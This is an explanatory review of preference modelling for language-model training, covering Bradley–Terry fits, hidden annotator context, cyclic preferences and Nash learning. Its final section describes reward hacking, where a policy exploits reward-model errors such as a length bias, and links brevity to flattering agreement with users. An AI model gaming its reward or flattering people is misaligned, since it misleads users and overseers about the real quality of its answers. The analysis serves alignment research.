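Two careful annotators can disagree because they imagine different users. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) use the economist Amartya Sen's term "basic" for a value judgment that is supposed to apply in all conceivable circumstances. They argue that many, perhaps most, choices between responses are not basic. The better answer to a medical question, for example, may depend on whether the person asking is a doctor.

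One prompt asks for a five-paragraph essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The first response covers vitamins and the history of Hawaiian pizza, and the second covers sales and supply chains. A student writing for a nutrition class should prefer the first, and a student entering a business competition should prefer the second. If users are split evenly between these purposes and 95% of each group choose the response that suits them, the overall vote is 50–50. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to all the votes estimates a reward gap of zero, although the gap within each group is 2.94.

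The team used GPT-4 Turbo to write over 20,000 examples in matched pairs. The two examples in a pair state different purposes, which reverses the preference between responses. Criteria are short statements of what matters in a response, and scenarios describe the user's situation. The table gives the percentage of correct choices for several models and for people, who checked 100 examples of each kind.

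| Judge | No context | Criteria stated | Scenario described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51.8 | 67.9 | 63.4 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 51.6 | 92.5 | 81.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.2 / 50.0 | 90.1 | 74.8 |
| The team's fine-tuned 7B reward model | 51.1 | 98.5 | 96.2 |
| People | – | 97.0 | 95.0 |

The first column had to be close to 50% because of how the team built the dataset. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the examples so that the right choice would be easy once the purpose was known. The other columns show that a stated purpose can determine which response is preferred in these examples, but they don't show how often an unstated purpose matters in ordinary data.

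The gains were smaller on real users' choices. For 1,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare language models, GPT-4 guessed a context from the prompt and the two responses. Adding this context raised the fine-tuned model's accuracy from 77.2% to 78.1%, while other models gained between 1 and 8 points. Accuracy reached 90.9% when GPT-4 also saw which response the user had chosen, but a context written with that knowledge can reveal the answer. Zhang and colleagues found ambiguous prompts in about a fifth of diverging pairs, which is probably a better guide to how often purpose matters.

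Pitis and colleagues also give a bound on the error in a predicted score gap when the user has one true purpose:

error ≤ error if the model knew the purpose + change in its predicted gap between the true and guessed purposes

If the gap is 3 for the nutrition student and −3 for the business student, a model that guesses the wrong student is off by 6, even if it would predict the gap perfectly once it knew who was asking. Stating the purpose in the prompt removes this error. The Bradley–Terry model can then hold for each purpose, as Pitis and colleagues assume.

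However, a reward model may ignore an explicitly stated purpose. When models were told to look for bad examples and rate poor responses higher, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct model still chose the originally preferred response 86.5% of the time on one benchmark, and GPT-4 Turbo did so 30.9% of the time. A judge that fully followed the instruction would have had a rate near zero.

### Minority objections and the Borda count

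In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) define hidden context as anything that affects a choice but is not given to the reward model, such as an unstated purpose or the annotator's mood or identity. They prove that when hidden context affects the choices, a Bradley–Terry model ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the average probability that a response beats another response chosen at random.

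This follows because, as in the earlier three-annotator cycle, predicted wins equal actual wins at the best fit. A response with a higher score has a better predicted chance against every opponent, so it has more predicted wins and therefore more actual wins. The proof assumes that annotators compare every pair equally often and that the model can give each response any score. It also adds a small penalty on large scores so that a best fit always exists.

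Suppose a user asks for a wedding speech. Response A contains a joke, B is the same speech without the joke, and C is a single sentence. Most people like the joke a little, but a fifth find it deeply insulting. Everyone chooses the response they value more.

| | A (joke) | B (no joke) | C (one sentence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to 80% of people | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Value to 20% of people | −10 | 1 | 0 |
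| Average value | −0.4 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Borda count | 80% | 60% | 10% |

A has the lowest average value but the highest Borda count, so the reward model ranks it first. The minority would make the same choices whether A were worth −1 or −1,000 to them, so the data don't show how strongly they object. Siththaranjan and colleagues give a similar example in which a chatbot for college applicants learns to leave out information about a grant for low-income students, because most of its users are well off and find it slightly annoying.

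The average value is not always the better guide, because it would let a few people with extreme preferences decide for everyone, which Siththaranjan and colleagues call potentially dangerous. The two rankings agree in some cases, for example when hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response's value.

A minority's favourite can even win under the Borda count. If only 60% of people like the joke, A still beats both B and C by 60 to 40, but its Borda count is 60% and B's is 70%, because everyone prefers B to C. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes more generally that Borda can pass over an option that wins every head-to-head contest. Removing C from the dataset would put A back in front. The majority could also achieve this by falsely claiming to prefer C to B, which would cut B's count to 40%.

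The choice of other responses to compare against matters most when two responses are nearly tied. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proves that DPO also follows the Borda count. In one example, people of two types split 49.8 to 50.2 between two responses. Raising a third response's share of the comparisons from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the first two, however much data the developers collect.

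In another of their examples, one third of people strongly prefer long summaries, one third strongly prefer short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium ones. The medium summary has the lowest average value but the highest Borda count. In their figures, though, it wins only 50.3% of the time against either alternative, which gives a score gap of about 0.01 that would hardly affect a policy. The problem is worse when annotators are consistent. If people always chose the summary they valued more, the medium one would win two thirds of the time and the gap would be 0.69.

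Siththaranjan and colleagues tested a real case of hidden context with Anthropic's dataset, in which some annotators chose the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. They trained one reward model on each half of the data and a third on all of it. They measured how often each model scored a harmful response above a safe one on jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

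| Training data | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness choices | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness choices | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

Training on a mix of two criteria, without recording which one applied, clearly made the model less safe than training on the harmlessness data alone would have. The result is weaker evidence for the Borda count, because almost any way of combining the two halves of the data would give a rate between 3.7% and 52.4%.

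### What pairwise choices cannot reveal

To train a separate model for each group hidden in their data, developers must first find the groups. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove that one choice between two responses from each person is not enough to do this, however many people take part. In their proof, half the population has exactly the opposite preferences to the other half, so every comparison splits 50–50, just as it would if everyone were indifferent between the responses.

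Asking each person to choose once among three responses can distinguish a divided population from an indifferent one, provided that each person's score is a weighted sum of known features and the responses vary enough. Suppose half of people prefer short responses and half prefer long ones, and each person picks their preferred length over a medium one 88% of the time. Offered all three lengths together, 44% choose the short response, 12% the medium one and 44% the long one. An indifferent population would choose each a third of the time.

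But the calculation assumes that each person follows Luce's rule, and adding a third option produces attraction and compromise effects, which violate that rule. If people choose the medium response more often because it is in the middle, opposed groups will look more indifferent than they are.

Asking the same people again avoids the third option. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, measure lasting disagreement by

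τ = 2 · (rate at which two people disagree − rate at which one person's two answers differ)

If two people disagree 50% of the time but each person changes their own answer only 10% of the time, τ is 0.8, close to its maximum of 1. If people also change their own answers 50% of the time, τ is zero. They may be choosing at random or breaking ties, and researchers can distinguish the two only by letting people declare a tie or abstain.

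The formula assumes that a person's two answers are linked only by that person's lasting tastes. If an annotator remembers the first answer and repeats it, a random choice will look like a firm preference. Removing unreliable annotators first would not be simple, because Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistency in harmfulness ratings varied continuously from person to person, with no separate group of bad annotators to exclude.

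## What does a Bradley–Terry fit return when its assumptions fail, and do other models do better?

Training a Bradley–Terry model gives every response a score, even when no set of scores can reproduce people's choices. When the choices depart only mildly from the model, the scores usually put the responses in the right order but space them wrongly. Newer models that don't reduce each response to a single score can exactly represent cycles, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. So far, their gains on ordinary benchmarks have been uneven, and there is little evidence that the gains come from representing cycles.

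### The right order with the wrong sizes

Suppose people choose A over B 75% of the time, B over C 75% of the time, and A over C 75% of the time. The ranking is clearly A, B, C, with no cycle. But the Bradley–Terry model multiplies odds along a chain, so odds of 3 to 1 in each of the first two comparisons imply odds of 9 to 1, or 90%, for A over C.

If annotators compare each pair equally often, the best fit scores A 0.76 above B and B 0.76 above C. It predicts 68% for A over B, 68% for B over C and 82% for A over C. All three percentages are wrong, although the ranking is right. An accuracy test would not detect the errors, because the model scores the more popular response higher in every pair and so matches 75% of choices, as a perfect model would. Its average loss is 0.575, barely above the perfect model's 0.562.

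The sizes also depend on which pairs the developers collected. In the table, annotators compare A with B as often as B with C, and only the number of A–C comparisons changes. The last column assumes a KL penalty β of 0.5 and a policy that starts out writing all three responses equally often.

| A–C comparisons for each A–B comparison | Predicted A over B, and B over C | Predicted A over C | How often the best policy writes A |
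|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 90% | 89% |
| 1 | 68% | 82% | 79% |
| 10 | 64% | 76% | 71% |

People's preferences are the same in every row. A developer who generates several responses and keeps the highest-scoring one gets A each time, so the errors don't affect the result. But reinforcement learning uses the sizes of the score gaps, so the policy changes with the choice of pairs. In other cases, the choice of pairs can change the order too, as in the Borda-count examples.

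### What the fit recovers

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, describe exactly what the loss aims for. If a share p of people choose A and the model predicts q, the loss is a constant plus the average over all compared pairs of

p · log(p / q) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p) / (1 − q))

This is the KL divergence between the real preference and the predicted one, which is zero when q equals p. The fit gives more weight to pairs that annotators compare more often, so ten times as many A–C comparisons bring the prediction for that pair close to 75% and push the predictions for the other two pairs further from the real preferences.

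More data cannot remove the error caused by a failed Bradley–Terry assumption. Pukdee and colleagues altered a set of artificial Bradley–Terry preferences so that no scores could reproduce them, but kept the best-fitting scores the same. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to about 131,000, the learned scores approached the best-fitting ones about equally well for both sets. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points for the original preferences, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 points for the altered ones.

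The paper also gives a condition under which the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right: for each prompt, the chosen and rejected responses come from two independent sources. Suppose a good writer produces A, B and C 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, a bad writer produces them 20%, 30% and 50% of the time, and the developers always mark the good writer's response as chosen. A is chosen and B rejected with probability 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, and the reverse happens with probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, so A beats B by 3 to 1. The same calculation gives 5 to 1 for B over C and 15 to 1 for A over C, so the odds multiply as they should. The correct score is

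r(x, y) = log(p₊(y | x) / p₋(y | x))

where p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities that the good and bad sources write the response.

Human annotators see both responses before deciding, so the chosen response depends on the rejected one. The Bradley–Terry model can still be right, because the theorem establishes only that whenever the model holds, some pair of independent sources would give the same preferences. Pukdee and colleagues suggest treating strong dependence as a warning sign, for example when annotators produce the chosen response by editing the rejected one, as happened for part of Llama 3's data. This is a fairly weak warning, since dependence is compatible with a perfect fit.

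A perfect fit can also mislead, because the result covers only pairs that occur in the data. Without any A–C comparisons, the model in the table reproduces both kinds of choice exactly but is off by 15 points on A against C. The same can happen with any dataset of isolated pairs, so developers need to know how well the scores predict comparisons that nobody made.

### Score gaps and connectivity

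According to Pukdee and colleagues, how well a reward model ranks new responses depends partly on the margin, their term for the true score gap between two responses. If the error in the estimated gap is smaller than the true gap, the order must be right, so near ties are the easiest pairs to get wrong.

The other is connectivity, which measures how well the compared pairs cover the differences that matter in the test. Take two candidate scoring functions, f and g. Connectivity is the smallest possible value of

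average squared difference between f's and g's score gaps on the training pairs / variance of f − g on the test responses

It is zero if two functions can make the same predictions on every training pair but different ones on the test data. For example, if annotators compare A only with B and C only with D, raising the scores of C and D by 10 changes no prediction on the training pairs, but could reverse the predicted preference between A and C.

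The two quantities combine in a lower bound on accuracy. For any positive k,

accuracy ≥ share of test pairs with a true gap of at least k − constant · complexity / (k² · connectivity)

The complexity term shrinks as the dataset grows. Setting k low enough to include near ties makes the subtracted term very large, so the bound guarantees almost nothing about them unless there is a lot of data.

To try this on real data, the team trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback.

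| Training data | Average learned score gap | Connectivity (× 10,000) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, which focuses on safety | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP has the smallest gaps but did better than both safety-related datasets, which may be due to its high connectivity. Four datasets are too few to confirm this. UltraFeedback would probably have done best whichever explanation is right, because it was tested on its own test set, and the dataset with the lowest connectivity did slightly better than Anthropic's, which connectivity doesn't explain. A scalar reward model also relabelled the test pairs, so the experiment couldn't detect preferences that no single score fits.

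### Is the right order enough?

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model doesn't need to get the sizes right. What they require is order consistency. If r is the true reward and r̂ the learned one, then for any two responses with different true rewards,

(r̂(A) − r̂(B)) · (r(A) − r(B)) > 0

Any increasing transformation of the true reward passes this test. The Bradley–Terry model is meant to predict the probability of each choice as well as the winner, which is harder.

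This is a good argument for methods that choose the best response separately for each prompt. But Sun and colleagues also write that such a transformation won't affect the results of optimisation, which is wrong for reinforcement learning in practice, because a policy learns habits that affect many prompts at once. Suppose a cautious style scores 1 on every prompt, while a bold style scores 1.8 on half of them and 0 on the rest. The cautious style has the higher average, 1 against 0.9. Squaring the scores keeps them all in the same order, but the bold style now has the higher average, 1.62 against 1. The KL penalty makes the sizes of the scores matter even with a single prompt.

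Their guarantee is also hard to apply to human choices. Under it, a model that agrees with nearly all of the annotators' labels will usually rank responses as the true reward would. Even at its loosest, the guarantee requires agreement with more than 85% of labels, well above the rates reported for InstructGPT and Llama 2.

Sun and colleagues propose a simpler method that doesn't use the difference between two scores. It trains an ordinary classifier to predict from each response alone whether that response won its comparison, and uses the log-odds of winning as the reward. Developers can use any standard classifier, including decision trees. In the example with three 75% preferences, A wins 75% of its comparisons, B 50% and C 25%, so the scores are 1.10, 0 and −1.10, again in the right order. But the classifier ignores the opponent, so a mediocre response compared only with terrible ones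 will get a high score. The Bradley–Terry model can take the weak opposition into account if it has other evidence about those responses.

### Near-certain preferences

Near ties make it hard to tell which response is better. When everyone makes the same choice, the winner is obvious, but the best-fitting score gap is infinite. According to Sun and colleagues, Azar and colleagues (2023) pointed out that this can cause DPO to overfit badly.

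The KL penalty provides little protection. With β at 0.5, a 99% preference multiplies the best policy's odds of writing A rather than B by about 9,800, and a 99.9% preference by about a million. At 100%, the best policy never writes B, whatever β is.

Azar and colleagues' alternative is to reward the policy for its probability of beating a fixed rival policy μ. As Zhang and colleagues set it out, the objective is to maximise

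P(π beats μ) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

A probability can't exceed 1, so raising it from 99% to 100% adds only 0.01 to the objective. With β at 0.5, the odds between two responses can change by a factor of at most e², or about 7, no matter how one-sided the choices are. A smaller β raises this limit but doesn't remove it.

Near-certain preferences also make predictions about other pairs unstable. Suppose A and B are both good, C is poor, and annotators have only compared A with C and B with C. The Bradley–Terry model then has to derive the preference between A and B from two landslides:

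odds of A over B = odds of A over C / odds of B over C

In an example from Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, A beats C 99% of the time and B beats C 98% of the time, which implies 67% for A over B. They then suppose that two trained models miss the first figure by about one percentage point, in opposite directions:

| Learned preference for A over C | Implied preference for A over B |
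|---|---|
| 98.01% | 50% |
| 99% | 67% |
| 99.99% | 99.5% |

The paper gives 0.96 for the last row, but its own formula gives 0.995. Near the middle row, changing the first column by one point moves the second by about 22 points. Careless errors have a similar effect. If A really beats C 99.99% of the time and annotators click the wrong response in 1% of all comparisons, the implied preference for A over B falls from 99.5% to 75%.

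Xu and Kankanhalli say that the region of high sensitivity is not negligible, but their formula for its size suggests that it is fairly small. If every combination of the two known preferences were equally likely, a change in one of them would be at least doubled in the model's prediction for A against B in about 7% of cases, and multiplied by ten or more in about 0.3%. These shares can be higher in real datasets, especially if developers keep only pairs on which annotators agree. The remedy is to compare A and B directly, even though that comparison is closer and individual votes on it will be less reliable.

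### A vector for each response

Ordinal regression and the other methods that use preference strength still give each response one score, so none of them can fit three preferences of 75%. A model that takes both responses as input together can fit them, because it can predict any preference for any pair. But choosing among 30 responses then takes 435 runs of the model, one for each pair, and its prediction may change when the two responses swap places.

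Zhang and colleagues' general preference model avoids both problems by giving each response a list of numbers. In the simplest version, A has two numbers, a₁ and a₂, and B has b₁ and b₂. The log-odds of choosing A over B are

s(A, B) = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁

Swapping the responses only flips the sign of the formula's result, so the two probabilities add up to 1. If the second number is 1 for every response, the formula becomes a₁ − b₁, which is the Bradley–Terry model.

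We can picture each response as an arrow on a flat surface. If all the arrows have length L, the formula becomes L² times the sine of the angle from A to B. The table shows the predictions for three responses at equal angles, with L² = 1.27.

| Angle from A to B, and from B to C | A over B, and B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | 55% | 61% |
| 60° | 75% | 75% |
| 120° | 75% | 25% |

At small angles the log-odds very nearly add, as in the Bradley–Terry model. At 60° the model reproduces the three 75% preferences exactly, and at 120° it produces a cycle. Longer lists have more pairs of numbers, and the log-odds are the sum over all the pairs. Zhang and colleagues prove that a long enough list can represent any set of preferences among a fixed number of responses. The network processes each response once, so 30 responses take 30 passes, plus some arithmetic that needs little compute.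 The network also uses the prompt to calculate a weight for each pair of numbers.

The general preference model was right 100% of the time on artificial cycles that the team built from UltraFeedback ratings, while the Bradley–Terry model was right 50% to 63% of the time. The paper compares the Bradley–Terry results to guessing, but a set of scores can get at most two of the three preferences in a cycle right, so 63% is close to the maximum of 67%. The datasets contained only cycles, and the team trained for 50 passes through the data and then tested on different pairs from the same dataset. The 100% therefore shows that the general preference model can represent cycles, but not that it can recognise a cyclic preference in unfamiliar responses.

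### Does the general preference model do better on ordinary data?

On RewardBench, the best general preference model scored 82.3% on average and a Bradley–Terry model scored 74.9% when both started from Gemma 2B, a small language model. When both started from the larger Llama 3.1 8B, they scored 91.9% and 90.6% respectively.

Cycles can't directly explain these gains, because RewardBench consists of isolated pairs and a scalar reward could in principle get every one of them right. The general model may have learned more from its training data, perhaps because cyclic preferences there distorted the Bradley–Terry scores, but nobody measured whether that data contained cycles.

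Another possible explanation is a difference in training. The general model's loss multiplies its scores by 10 before applying the logistic function, but the Bradley–Terry loss given in the paper doesn't. This could change how quickly a model learns. In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) later trained both kinds of model with the same factor and tested them on RewardBench 2, where a model must usually pick the best of four responses. The general model's advantage largely disappeared. With Gemma 2B, the Bradley–Terry model scored 55.9%, while the general model scored 55.3% with two numbers per response and 56.4% with four. With Llama 3.1 8B, the scores were 70.1%, 70.1% and 69.7%, in the same order. The benchmark also differed, so this doesn't prove that the factor caused the large original gain, but it does suggest that the gain is fragile.

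Zhang and colleagues also trained policies with both kinds of model and compared them on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark on which an AI judge compares responses with those of a reference model. Across 12 matched comparisons judged by GPT-4 Turbo, the general preference model gave a higher raw win rate every time, but after a correction for response length it was ahead in only two. In the most extreme case, the policy trained with the general model averaged 3,249 tokens per response, compared with 1,969 for the one trained with the Bradley–Terry model. The team suggests that the general model may be better at rewarding comprehensive answers, but most of the improvement could equally come from a preference for long ones.

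### A policy that no other policy beats

Once preferences can form cycles, there may be no best response for a policy to aim at. Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced in 2023, changes the goal. It treats training as a game in which two policies each write a response and a preference model decides which is better. The aim is to find the policy π that does best against its strongest possible opponent π′:

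max over π, min over π′ of P(π beats π′)

Both players have the same options, so the solution, a Nash equilibrium, is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time.

If one response beats all the others, as A does in the example of three 75% preferences, the solution is to write it every time. In Condorcet's cycle, where each preference has a two-thirds majority, the solution is to write each response a third of the time. The solution is less obvious when the majorities in a cycle differ in size. Suppose 40% of people rank the responses A, B, C, another 40% rank them C, A, B, and 20% rank them B, C, A. Then 80% prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A.

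| Response | Average share of votes against the other two | How often the equilibrium policy writes it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 20% |
| B | 40% | 20% |
| C | 50% | 60% |

With equal numbers of comparisons, a Bradley–Terry model would rank A first. The equilibrium policy mostly writes C, because C beats A and A easily beats the only response that beats C. That makes the policy hard to beat, but it's not obvious that users are better off, because they read one response at a time and nobody is trying to exploit the policy's weaknesses.

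Nash learning solves one problem with scores. In the wedding-speech example where 60% of people like the joke, its solution is the speech with the joke, regardless of which other pairs people compare. This still doesn't help the minority who find the joke insulting.

Nash learning without a KL penalty handles near ties poorly. If 51% of people prefer A to B, the equilibrium policy always writes A, just as it would if 99% did. If the estimate falls to 49%, the policy always writes B. A KL penalty makes this change gradual.

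Developers approximate the equilibrium by having the policy compete with itself. In self-play preference optimisation (SPPO), the policy writes several responses to each prompt, the preference model estimates how often each beats the others, and training changes the probabilities according to

new probability ∝ old probability · exp(η · P(response beats current policy))

where η sets the size of the step. Each response again gets a single number, but the number changes as the policy does, which is what allows the method to deal with cycles.

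The guarantee applies to the average of the policies from all T rounds, and its error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. Cutting the error by a factor of ten takes 100 times as many rounds, and Zhang and colleagues report results for only three rounds. When preferences are truly cyclic, the latest policy may keep shifting towards whichever response beats the one it currently favours, even as the average converges.

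### Separating the ranking from the cycles

Huang and colleagues combine a Bradley–Terry score with the general preference model:

s(A, B) = (r_A − r_B) + c(A, B)

This resembles the earlier split of log-odds into a linear and a cyclic part, except that a network learns both parts from the text. The second part, c, is the formula with lists of numbers, and is meant to capture only cycles. Suppose A is preferred to B, B to C, and A to C, each 75% of the time, so that each preference has log-odds of 1.10. The scores for A, B and C would be 0.73, 0 and −0.73. The cyclic part would add 0.37 to A over B and to B over C, and subtract 0.37 from A over C. This requires one more number per response.

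The combined model's separate score is meant to help when one response beats every member of a cycle. The general preference model can't represent this with two numbers per response, because a response beats only those whose arrows lie in the half circle ahead of its own, and the arrows in a cycle point all the way round. Four numbers are enough for some cycles. Huang and colleagues claim that for any fixed length of list, some cycles can't be represented together with a dominant response. Their proof is unconvincing because it fixes the cycle's arrows in advance, and their own construction with four numbers represents the same cycle in a way that allows a dominant response. A separate score may still make such preferences easier to learn. In a test on artificial data with one dominant response and a three-way cycle, the combined model learned faster and reached higher accuracy than the general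 model with four numbers.

The gains on RewardBench 2 are small. The better of two combined models scored 57.6% with Gemma 2B and 71.0% with Llama 3.1 8B, which is 1.2 and 0.9 points above the best alternative. The paper emphasizes the benchmark's "Ties" section, in which several answers are equally correct. With Llama, the combined model scored 74.51% there and the Bradley–Terry model scored 73.53%. Those percentages fit a set of 102 questions, so the difference is one question.

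Small design choices mattered about as much. Removing the limit on vector length for the larger of the two Llama models raised the score from 70.7% to 71.3%, above any of the full models.

### Cycles or extra capacity?

Model size does not fully explain these gains. Huang and colleagues' better model uses three numbers per response and outperformed the general preference model with four. But their addition to that model was an ordinary Bradley–Terry score, which suggests that a single ranking accounts for most of what the benchmarks measure.

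The two parts did not separate cleanly either. The cyclic part contains no ranking only if the vectors average to zero across responses. In one trained model, each vector had a length of 1 and the average was about (0.13, −0.51). Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the cyclic part may therefore contain some of the ranking. If so, it partly acts as a second reward score, and an improvement from adding it would not be evidence of cycles.

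Their best policy results point the same way. They trained policies with a version of SPPO that changes the weights of the two parts from round to round. In round t, the setting used in the main experiments multiplies the ranking part by 1 + 1/√t and the cyclic part by 1 − 1/√t:

| Round | Weight of the ranking part | Weight of the cyclic part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.71 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 1.58 | 0.42 |

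The first round ignores cycles, and the last gives the cyclic part less than half its normal weight. With the Gemma preference model, this schedule raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 43.0% to 44.75%. On Arena Hard, the policy scored 46.8%, compared with 42.1% for the general preference model and 40.9% for the Bradley–Terry model, both trained with ordinary SPPO. Some of that lead may come from doubling the ranking scores at the start, which a developer could also do with a plain Bradley–Terry model. The paper's main comparison doesn't include a Bradley–Terry model trained that way.

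A fair test would give a scalar reward model the same number of parameters, scaling and training schedule as the newer models, then compare them on triples of responses that people had judged repeatedly. If the newer models do better only on triples where the log-odds of preferring A to B and B to C don't sum to the log-odds of preferring A to C, they have learned something about human preferences that a single score can't express. An equally large gain on the other triples would mean that the improvement has another cause.

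## How do these errors become a reward that a policy can exploit?

Training moves a policy towards whatever the reward model scores highly, whether or not the score is right. Reward hacking occurs when the policy gains reward by exploiting the reward model's errors instead of by giving better responses. Near ties can contribute to this because annotators may settle them by habit, such as by picking the longer response, and the reward model can learn to apply that habit to every response it scores. The reward model may also give equally good responses different scores or exaggerate small differences in quality. Annotators' random mistakes are much less dangerous.

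### Random mistakes mostly average out

Flipping a random 30% of labels makes a 90% preference look like a 66% one, so the score gap shrinks from 2.20 to 0.66, but the preferred response still scores higher. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reports that random flips did not affect reward models' performance until 30–40% of labels were wrong, although the predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5. A policy trained on such scores may improve too little, but random errors do not push it consistently in the wrong direction.

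Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) ran a larger test in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judgment to label 300,000 pairs of responses. In one version of the data, the response with the higher true score always won. In the other, they drew each winner at random using the Bradley–Terry formula, which changed 33.6% of the labels. They trained small reward models on between 600 and 300,000 pairs, then used each one to pick the best of up to 8,192 responses to new prompts.

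Their theory limits the improvement in true reward to roughly

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(pM)})

Here σ is the spread of true rewards, M is the number of comparisons, p is the share of possible responses relevant to a given prompt, and K is the maximum KL divergence of the policy from the starting model. Improvement should therefore grow with √log M when data are the limiting factor. For reward models of the same sizes, a curve of this shape explained 98.9–99.2% of the variation in the best improvement without noise and 94.7–96.3% with noise.

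The trend persisted, but the noise may still have reduced the reward. Aouad and colleagues fitted the height and steepness of each curve separately, and they do not report how much reward was lost to noise. They also used neither human labels nor actual policy training. Most importantly, their noise was exactly the kind that the Bradley–Terry model assumes. It fell mostly on close pairs and favoured no feature of the responses, so unlimited data would recover the true scores.

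With limited data, random errors still make selection worse, because the highest-scoring response is often one that the reward model overrates. If true quality and the errors are normally distributed with equal variance, picking the highest-scoring response gives about 71% of the improvement that a perfect model would. Choosing from more candidates still raises average quality in this case. It can lower quality only if a few errors are enormous or the errors depend on something that the policy can change.

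### A tie-breaker ends up in every score

Suppose annotators choose A over B with log-odds of

2 × (quality gap) + 0.3 × (length gap)

where one unit of length is 20 words. The table shows how often they would choose A.

| A's quality minus B's | A's length minus B's | Log-odds | Choose A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 57% |
| 0.1 | −1 | −0.1 | 48% |
| 1 | −1 | 1.7 | 85% |
| 1 | −10 | −1.0 | 27% |

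When two responses differ by one unit of length, length changes the majority's choice only if the quality gap is below 0.15. But the reward that fits these choices perfectly is 2 × quality + 0.3 × length, and it adds the length term to every response's score. A policy that adds ten units of length therefore gains 3 points, as much as it would from 1.5 units of quality. More data would make the estimate of the 0.3 coefficient more precise but would not remove the length term.

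How far the policy goes depends on how much its responses vary to begin with. If a feature follows a bell curve with standard deviation s in the starting model's responses, and has weight w in the reward, the best policy shifts its average by

w · s² / β

With the KL penalty β at 0.5 and standard deviations of 3 units for length and 0.5 for quality, the policy's responses become 1 unit better but also 5.4 units (108 words) longer. The extra length is unnecessary, yet it accounts for 1.6 of the 3.6 points of reward gained.

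In that example, length affects every choice a little. A strict tie-breaker would apply only when quality is equal, and some written guidelines include this kind of rule. The guidelines in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) let annotators consider length, fluency, politeness and formatting only when the responses are otherwise tied, though annotators can also declare a tie. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) has annotators compare the reasoning only when the final outputs are close in quality.

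A reward that adds up weighted features cannot use length only to break ties, because with any positive weight on length, enough extra length outweighs better quality. Suppose half of the pairs in a dataset have equal quality and the rest differ by one unit of quality, while length always differs by one unit. People choose the longer response in 57% of ties and the better response in 88% of the other pairs, regardless of length. The best fit gives length a weight of about 0.21 in every pair, so ten extra units of length slightly outweigh one unit of quality, even though people would never let length override quality. If only a tenth of pairs are ties, the weight falls to about 0.06. A growing share of close pairs, as in Llama 2's data, could therefore make a reward model easier to exploit even if the annotators' habits stayed the same.

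### Which features decide close calls?

Most of the evidence is indirect. For example, length came first in Zhang and colleagues' list of likely causes of disagreement. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that chosen responses in its data averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, and concluded that length alone distinguishes them poorly.

That is reassuring about how strongly length predicts individual choices, but less reassuring about what happens when a policy is trained to maximise the reward. In the first example, if every pair were a tie with a length gap of one unit, the chosen responses would be only 0.15 units longer on average, yet a policy could still exploit the 0.3 weight on length. An average difference of 16 characters is compatible with a small preference for length or with none.

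A preference for longer answers may also be justified. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that people often favour more detailed responses, which tend to be longer. Researchers could separate a preference for detail from a preference for length by lengthening a response without adding anything useful, then checking whether people prefer the longer version.

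Agreement with the user can also be linked to response length. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) analysed 14,375 responses from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter, after allowing for differences between models and prompts. This finding is about what models write, not what annotators prefer, but it means a reward for brevity could also favour flattery.

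Lamparth and colleagues cite older evidence that policies amplify such features. The studies found a link between length and learned rewards, and wordy policies after both reinforcement learning and DPO. But amplification isn't inevitable. When Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 policy against a recent reward model, the policy's stated confidence and its accuracy on factual questions stayed at their starting levels.

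Researchers could identify which features act as tie-breakers by estimating each feature's effect separately for slight and strong preferences. A feature that mattered only in slight preferences would be a tie-breaker, while one that mattered equally in both would be a more general preference or a bias.

### Unequal scores for equally good answers

A reward model can score two equally good answers differently even if no annotator compared them, because similar responses in the training data may have won or lost by luck. For example, Chen and colleagues' translation model strongly favoured one response in most tied pairs that were not in its training data.

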